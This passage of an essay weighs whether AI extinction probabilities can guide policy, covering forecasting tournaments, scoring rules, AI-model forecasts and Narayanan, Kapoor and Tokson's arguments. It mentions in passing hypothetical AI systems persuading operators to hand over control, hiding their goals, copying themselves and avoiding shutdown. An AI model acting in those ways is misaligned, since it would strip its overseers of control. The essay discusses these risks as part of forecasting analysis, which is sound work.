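The choice of cases can also decide the answer in advance. Scott Alexander, who takes extinction risk seriously, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. A sceptic can count about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and arrive at a probability near 0%. Someone who is worried can count about a dozen times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, and arrive at a probability near 100%. The second count is shakier,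 because a species can disappear by evolving into its successor. But more counting can't settle which list AI belongs on, and Alexander says neither side can win this game of "reference class tennis" by playing it.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of extinction risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about it. They had eight weeks to read, argue and revise their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which covered extinction and a near-total collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents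 after humans arrived. At the end, the sceptics' median probability was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. Rosenberg's article on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

### The asteroid comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good enough theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. For example, a person who has never seen anyone roll dice can still work out that the chance of two sixes is 1 in 36. Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impact is the only extinction risk for which people have something close to such a theory.

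Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and from these they can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record, including those large enough to destroy a civilisation. To find out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, they can calculate from nuclear test data and some physics how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide.

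Suppose, with invented numbers, that impacts of a certain energy happen once every 1,000 years and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. Suppose also that ruining agriculture takes 1,000 times as much energy. Three tenfold increases make an impact 125 times rarer, so a catastrophic one would happen every 125,000 years on average. The probability for any one century would be about 0.08%. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute one of the three inputs, which scientists can then check.

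This works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. When the events depend on people, a similar extrapolation can fail even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tried such an extrapolation on terrorism. Researchers had compiled records of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a regular pattern in which attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone on Earth and got a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the number very seriously.

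The recorded attacks span about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The researchers had also found that the exponent, which determines how quickly deadlier attacks become rarer, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Raising the exponent by one makes the resulting estimate ten million times smaller across seven orders of magnitude.

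There is even less basis for estimating the risk from AI. Too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and titotal points out that any trend would describe current systems, whereas people are worried about future ones. Some researchers have tried to derive when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimating how much computation a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if they were correct, they would only help predict when such a machine might exist, not whether people could control it.

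A reader who commented on the essay in AI as Normal Technology noticed another difference. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk as if people did nothing, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. But AI exists only if people build it, so if they do nothing there is no risk to calculate. A baseline in which companies make AI more capable but not safer doesn't help much either, because companies already work on control to give customers a product that does what they ask.

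The reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk, because a forecaster can state what they assume people will do, as Marcus Williams of OpenAI did with his 70%. Without a stated assumption, a figure combines judgements about how dangerous the technology is and how well people will respond to it. In the 2023 study, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not necessarily because they had come to see the technology as safer.

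### Personal judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They do not accept that judgement is an independent source of knowledge, because a forecaster's intuition about AI must still come from past cases or from some idea of how AI works. A forecaster who gives only a number avoids having to explain which of these it came from.

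Their main evidence is the disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament. They compare the AI experts' upper quartile with the superforecasters' lower quartile and find at least a hundredfold difference. The medians were much closer. Even so, if some participants had had a good method, the others would probably have moved towards it during months of argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons participants gave. Some imagined an AI system persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one that lowered the Earth's temperature to make computers run faster and accidentally killed everyone, or one that went looking for resources in space and left people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think the forecasters had special knowledge that made their hunches better than anyone else's.

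They add that a careful forecaster must allow for any model being wrong, and no model can supply the probability of its own failure. This matters most when the risk is small. If a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the guess about the model. Asteroid forecasts also depend on such a guess, so this argument can't show that guesswork always makes a probability worthless. But the asteroid guess corrects a calculated risk, and AI forecasters have very little calculation to correct.

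The way the question is asked can affect the answer even more than whether experts or superforecasters are answering. titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates, whose median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

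titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards whatever number they have just seen. Lightning may have pulled the answers down, but percentages may also have pushed them up, since people rarely use a percentage below 1% in everyday life. The researchers changed the examples and the format together, so the result can't separate the two effects. Experts who have thought about AI for years may also be much harder to influence than the general public.

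Modesty can also push estimates up. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Being 99% sure that it won't seems arrogant to him, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. He was right to be unsure, but he treated his ignorance as a reason to give a fairly large number.

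Ranking dangers by their estimated probability creates a further problem. A later article, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), applies the "optimizer's curse" to such rankings. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and people's estimates can be up to ten times too high or too low. The top-ranked danger will probably have an estimate close to 1%, although it is no more likely than the other nine. The effect is largest for the dangers people know least about. titotal warns that the article is not rigorous science, and its factor of 50,000 shouldn't be used to correct anyone's figure.

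Biases can make the estimates too low as well as too high. titotal also mentions normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present, which leads people to underestimate disasters. Averaging thousands of survey answers doesn't remove a bias that most respondents share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share one, because many of them chose the field believing that AI would change the world.

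All this is compatible with putting a probability on an event that can happen only once, a practice Alexander defends in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that if experts call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely" for humans, a space agency still needs to know whether they mean 5% or 25%, and that giving a number is more efficient than using a series of adverbs. He also denies that a probability has to reflect how much someone knows, since a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and so does a coin that might be biased, if nobody knows in which direction.

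Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about unique events but disagree about what a government can do with the number. Ten more tosses could greatly change the estimate for the suspicious coin but would not change anyone's estimate for the fair one. A government that knew only that both had a 50% chance would not know whether it was worth waiting for more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why the same probability can call for different decisions. They say that AI extinction forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

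Alexander says that probabilities about AI should be held more lightly than probabilities about Mars. But he also says that someone with no knowledge at all should give a 50% chance that AI is capable of destroying the world, and that people give a lower number because they know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed it. The 50% is hard to justify because it comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, and someone who divided it into three would start at 33%. Alexander makes much the same objection when he rejects other people's argument that extinction has a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes. He says nothing guarantees that the outcomes are equally likely.

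Specialists have also criticised how these numbers are used. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, finds that each method has advantages and none is best overall. It recommends wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. It also finds that people in the field still often cite figures from badly executed studies when more robust ones exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with that criticism, but the review implies that some estimates deserve more trust than others.

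### Splitting the risk into steps

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that Narayanan and Kapoor were too quick to reject past cases as a guide. AI extinction as a whole has no precedent, but he says that each part does, so a forecaster can estimate each part's probability from its precedents and multiply the results.

Tokson gives no probabilities of his own. The guesses in this table are invented to show what happens when two people follow his method:

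| Step | Some of Tokson's precedents | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI with general abilities beyond their own | Machines that beat people at chess and Go; rapid recent progress | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The AI's goals conflict with human interests | A system told to sort data quickly that deleted it all; companies that act against the public interest | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Humanity dies out as a result | Species wiped out by humans or by invasive animals | 0.05 | 0.6 |
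| All three | | 0.1% | 43% |

The second person's answer is 432 times the first person's, although their guesses at the individual steps differ by factors of only 4.5, 8 and 12. Splitting the risk into steps explains the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, as with the five steps from existing systems to extinction. To resolve it, the precedents would have to narrow the range of guesses at each step.

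Rosenberg and colleagues asked a sceptical group and a concerned group how likely it was that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of work would exist by 2100. The median answer was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Dividing each group's overall probability of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough probability of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after such AI arrived.

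Tokson's precedents are much less helpful there. He notes that since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. This shows that a more capable species can be very dangerous to others, but not how likely any particular species is to die out. People exterminated the dodo, for example, but rats have thrived. Tokson concedes that his precedents match AI extinction only in some respects, but replies that the same is true of any prediction about something new.

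Some of the disagreement about the later steps was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as the loss of half the population, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. The sceptics expected that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. Which date is closer to the truth matters a lot for deciding whether to regulate AI this decade.

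Multiplication can also go wrong when the steps are related. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6% before rounding. Trump won the nomination. Silver probably erred by ignoring that surviving the early stages would raise Trump's chances in the later ones. If the first stage had been 50% and each of the other five 80%, the total would have been 16%.

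The same mistake is possible with AI. A machine that outperforms people at most things would probably also be better at hiding its goals from them, so forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Even if they do this correctly, their total will be too low if they miss a route to extinction, such as deliberate misuse by people. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to doubt that arguments with several logical steps were useful for forecasting, while the concerned group gave them more weight. Tokson's method is therefore most likely to persuade people who were already worried.

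Someone unsure about every step can use a range of values instead of single guesses. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, Bates puts the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. But Bates warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

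Suppose someone considers 0.1%, 1% and 30% equally plausible values for the risk. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 10.4%, nearly all of it from the highest value. Bates is right that the mean is a poor description of what that person thinks the world is probably like. But the mean is the correct probability to use when deciding whether to take a bet, because the 30% possibility counts even if it is unlikely to be true. So two people with the same beliefs could honestly summarise them as "probably around 1%" and "10%".

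### Numbers that change with the evidence

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus and helped to run the 2023 study, defends the numbers on different grounds. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts but hide them in words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" extinction risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She has found a weakness in their essay, because they have no more past cases or theory to support that prediction than other people have for theirs. They promised to defend it in a later essay.

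She also rejects their complaint that the tournament might give different figures if repeated. She thinks forecasts should change, and that the changes are informative. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same period, news organisations published articles confidently saying that Russia wouldn't invade.

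Russia's invasion was a favourable case for forecasters, who had a stream of news about a specific threat and found out within weeks whether they were right. For AI, Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the extinction risk at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. A huge AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

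The first person's change breaks the rules of probability. Out of a million equally likely futures, this person believes that AI causes extinction in one and that the cyberattack happens in 10,000. Once the attack has happened, only those 10,000 futures remain, so the probability of extinction is at most one in 10,000, a tenth of Hickman's figure. To reach one in a thousand, the person would have had to start at one in 100,000 or higher, or give the attack a chance of 0.1% or less. The second person's change is fine, provided that they would have lowered their probability to 9.2% if no attack had happened.

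Hickman's main point still holds after the correction. An event that someone thought very unlikely can change their estimate a hundredfold, while someone who expected it barely needs to change theirs. Using numbers makes this difference visible, and it also made it possible to find the mistake. If the first person had gone from "negligible" to "quite unlikely", nobody could have shown that the change was too large.

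But the mistake also shows how hard it is to reason about very small probabilities, even for someone who works with forecasts. Officials have the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, while they would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Khan's number was clear, but people still drew opposite conclusions from it about how worried she was.

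Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a sceptic who updates consistently. The sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, they raise their estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, they lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two new estimates, weighted by their chances, is the original 1%, as consistency requires. A sceptic who writes down both estimates in advance shows others what evidence would change their mind, which is more useful to a policymaker than the 1% alone.

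The researchers asked both groups to look for questions of this kind. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Many sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said they would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without one. Yet the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would probably remain in 2030.

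## 2024: whether a forecaster's record can vouch for the number

A forecaster who can't explain a number can still point to a good record as a reason to trust it. A campaign manager would be wise to listen to someone who has called elections accurately for 20 years, even if that person relies on hunches they can't put into words. If superforecasters or AI experts had that kind of record, their extinction probabilities might deserve some trust despite the lack of past cases and theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that no record can justify such trust for AI extinction, partly because a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

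### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AI extinction at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is no reason to prefer the first forecaster's figure, because that person may be slightly better on everyday questions and still hugely overstate tail risks (very unlikely events with very large consequences).

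They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

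If G's minimum is ε (here 0.01) and an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Integrating this over p from 0 to ε gives an average gap of ε³/3, or about 0.00000033 per forecast. With the logarithmic score, the expected gap for one such event is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), and the average over all forecasts is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

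Chance affects the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a forecaster's score at about 0.1, so a single score typically lies about 0.3 from the average. Averaging N forecasts reduces this to √(0.1/N), which has to be much smaller than the gap before F's lead becomes clear. That takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, it is "simply empirically undetectable".

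These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If G gets more toss-ups than F, G's score will be worse for reasons unrelated to skill, and such differences take an enormous number of forecasts to even out. But forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers 99% of the time and differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%.

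The first row of this table gives Narayanan and Kapoor's results. The other rows are a recalculation that does not appear in their essay:

| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, as published | On the order of 100 million | On the order of 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, with constant factors included | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
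| The same for both | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

On their own assumptions, Narayanan and Kapoor slightly understated their case. When both forecasters answer the same questions, however, the variance of the difference between their logarithmic scores is only about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of leading, the expected gap must be 1.645 standard deviations, which takes 1.645² × 4/ε² forecasts, or about 108,000. If all the questions are about tail risks, F and G disagree a hundred times as often, so a hundredth as many forecasts are enough. The calculation assumes that chance variation in the scores follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when so few of the events happen, but a more exact method gives the same orders of magnitude.

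Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, about three would happen on average, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The record would therefore be good evidence that the forecaster's 1% is too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect the exaggeration, but they are probably right that forecasters' existing records wouldn't reveal it. Few forecasters, if any, have answered hundreds of unrelated questions about events that rare. Someone who has mostly forecast elections and wars could share G's habit with little effect on their scores.

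### From everyday questions to extinction

Even a thousand accurate forecasts about dam failures and bank collapses would not settle whether the forecaster's skill extended to AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an election forecaster with an excellent record who predicts, without any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They say the prediction shouldn't change anyone's mind about aliens, because elections and alien landings have too little in common. This is the reference-class problem applied to the forecaster's record instead of the event.

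Researchers also know little about how well forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that scientists don't want to wait fifty years for an experiment's results, but it cites one encouraging study of twenty-five-year forecasts by people.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided waiting for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. When researchers tried it on real questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. According to AI as Normal Technology, the method's defenders assume that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another's answers than to look for the truth.

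Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. A forecaster who spends a week studying the likely effects of a lockdown can find data on infections and earlier lockdowns, but one studying AI extinction will mostly find other people's arguments. The institute has also published the tournament's medians, so anyone who enters a similar tournament can start from those, adjust them slightly for recent news, and probably do well. The answers would then cluster more tightly even if nobody had learned anything.

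Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility of copying when discussing why estimates may be too high, but copying a published median could just as easily keep estimates too low. It also can't explain the 2022 figures, because the participants had no earlier tournament results to copy.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Their other reasons do suggest an upward bias. They think many people enter AI research because they believe in AI's power, and that colleagues reinforce this belief. They say that in the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also suspect that worry about AI draws people into forecasting, since many forecasters are also part of effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to existential risk. They don't claim that any individual forecaster is biased.

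In the tournament, AI experts gave much higher extinction probabilities than superforecasters, as one would expect if people who choose the field overrate AI's power. But the superforecasters' median was only 0.38%, which is hard to explain if forecasting mainly attracts people who fear AI. Such a bias could still have raised their median from an even lower figure.

Survey non-response is a more serious problem, though it is unclear which way it skews the results. Suppose one in ten invited researchers reply to a survey, and half of those who reply give extinction at least a 10% chance. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer, but so may enthusiasts who want to correct them.

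Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, and no later success can make up for it. The forecasting site Metaculus adopted the score partly for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a vague idea of a risk should rationally give an estimate near the top of their range.

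This isn't quite right. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The answer with the best expected logarithmic score is the average, 0.505%. Answering 0.01% falls short of that score by about ten times as much, in expectation, as answering 1%. A nervous forecaster therefore has some reason to err upwards, but one who wants the best expected score should give the average. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the mean of a forecaster's range, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by their "true belief".

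A mean above the median is still the right number for a bet, so it isn't an exaggeration. The infinite penalty also had little effect on the tournament's extinction figures, because the institute used reciprocal scoring to reward those forecasts.

Forecasters might also underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to think so less persuasive and leave them out of the essay. They explain that people are using high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom, and so have to answer concerns about upward bias. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify such policies.

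That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to defend a law, but it can't show that an estimate is too high. Someone who checks a 3% estimate only for upward biases will conclude that it should be lower, whether the truth is 0.03% or 30%. Opponents of regulation also use low figures. Yann LeCun, for example, treats the risk as effectively zero, and if he is wrong, people could die because governments did too little.

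### How the tournament's forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by 2025. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

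The AI questions included scores on three tests of language models and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
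| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But better language models helped with all four results, so someone who underestimated that one development would have been wrong four times. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see the misses as a single large error and expect forecasters to do better in future.

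Other experts suspect that forecasters' usual method works badly for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. People who reason from a big idea usually do worse, but in AI they may have done better by assuming that models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Forecasters also kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast as another failure.

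On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both climate technology and AI. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people overrate the field they have chosen, although even the experts underestimated progress in AI.

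The results also weaken the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that anyone who puts any stock in the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. They gave this advice because earlier research had found that domain experts forecast less well. In the tournament, the two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall, and the domain experts were closer on the AI results. Both groups clearly outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, but individually, their members failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

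The institute then tested whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction by dividing participants into four groups by accuracy and comparing their long-range estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy within the tournament therefore gives no extra support to sceptics, who often mention that the people with the best forecasting records gave the lowest extinction figures, or to people who are worried about extinction.

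The test was weak, though. It had only 38 questions, many about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so luck had a large effect on who looked accurate. That could make a real connection between skill and views on extinction hard to detect. The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

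Underestimating AI's progress is also different from underestimating its danger. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics and worried experts disagree mainly about what happens after very capable AI arrives. A sceptic who concludes from the Olympiad result that such AI will come sooner can still expect people to keep control of it. But the errors do show that Narayanan and Kapoor shouldn't have considered only upward biases, because forecasters' best-documented mistake about AI is expecting too little of it.

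### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can answer a thousand questions about rare events more easily than people can. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which publishes forecasts by four leading models. According to AIRO, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute repeats the exercise every week and publishes the median.

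The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. On the main question, the models gave a 0.47% chance that a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause would kill at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030, rising to 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts on the institute's panel gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% on a similar question that spring. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times twelve days after the launch, put the models' figure for 2050 at less than 5%. Weekly updates to the forecasts may explain why his figure is lower than the paper's.

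Narayanan advises that expert panel and thinks it is extremely valuable. But when he and Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the latest extinction estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

The case for trusting the models rests on their records. In July 2026 the institute announced that an AI model had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, accepts that AI now forecasts almost as well as skilled humans. But it compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches and says models are sometimes too confident.

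The models' agreement is also weak evidence. At launch, two of the four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may share errors, although their estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models can also find published human estimates through web search, which could lead to the same copying that Narayanan and Kapoor feared in human tournaments.

AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first forecasts how the best AI system will score on an index of capabilities six months later. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. A policymaker would find such conditional forecasts more useful than a single figure. But Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when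 the institute tested it about a year earlier.

AIRO is more useful for checking forecasters because it also covers smaller disasters, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI acting against people's intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees an advantage in covering smaller losses because people can observe them, and they "might well tell us something about larger risks". He also asks whether exchanging p(doom) figures starts serious conversations about AI or helps people avoid them.

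The value of the smaller losses as a test depends on how closely their causes resemble those of extinction. A model could forecast the cost of cyberattacks very accurately because it represents ransomware and insurance claims well, and still be no use for predicting whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. The weekly updates add less evidence than 52 separate forecasts would, because they all concern the same event and a single outcome settles them. A poor record would be more informative than a good one. If the models repeatedly gave a 5% chance to losses that almost never happened, or 0.1% to losses that happened often, that would be good reason to distrust their figures for 2100 as well.

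## 2024: whether government may act without a reliable number

Governments often act on dangers that nobody can measure, so they don't necessarily have to leave AI alone just because nobody can give a reliable probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further argument to support their policy advice. In AI as Normal Technology they offer two, one about what a government owes the people it restricts and one about what goes wrong when someone multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous loss. In a September 2024 reply, Tokson argues that regulators have always had to work with uncertainty, and that uncertainty is a reason for caution when the worst outcome is bad enough.

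### The reasons a government owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who doubts the published odds on the Kentucky Derby can decline to bet, but they have to obey a law even if they doubt the probability behind it. A politician who acts on a forecaster's probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. If the forecaster has only a hunch, the politician has no explanation to give the people whose freedom the law limits.

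Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy is expensive and some people pay much more than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt. A small company that had built its product on such a model might have to start again to reduce a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could convince the company to accept this. For the same reason, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so if neither side can show what the risk is, developers remain free to release their models.

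Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the numbers help officials who take them seriously. Lina Khan thought her 15% estimate made her an optimist, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather experts spoke as bluntly as the Center for AI Safety did in its one-sentence statement, although they strongly disagree with it.

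Narayanan and Kapoor would accept policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They would also let officials use forecasts for less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, without having to satisfy every reasonable person. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they believed this, they would support making the safe arrival of such machines a global priority. But the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they consider a poor guide to what AI can do in the world.

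Tokson objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws and prevent most new ones. He is right if the principle requires every reasonable person to accept the estimate behind a law. But their exception for less drastic measures suggests a milder rule, under which more severe restrictions need stronger justification.

Even the milder rule doesn't settle which belief a law depends on. Many reasonable people reject the claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but fewer would reject the claim that nobody has shown the chance to be below one in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say nobody can know. A government that relies only on the weaker claim therefore has much less to prove.

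Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is stricter than that. It requires a policy to be helpful even if the risk is negligible, so a measure whose only benefit is a lower chance of extinction fails, however little it costs. A commenter on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. That seems a fair question, since Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk is unknown. A government that applied only their test would be well prepared if the risk turned out to be small, but might be badly prepared if it turned out to be large.

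### Tokson's case for precaution

Tokson asks readers to imagine that scientists at a government agency report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They can't quantify the risk, but most researchers in the field think it is remarkably dangerous. He thinks it would be absurd for the agency to do nothing until someone produced an exact figure. Governments have acted on guesses and rough estimates about climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, and he says scholars have recognised for over a century that this is necessary.

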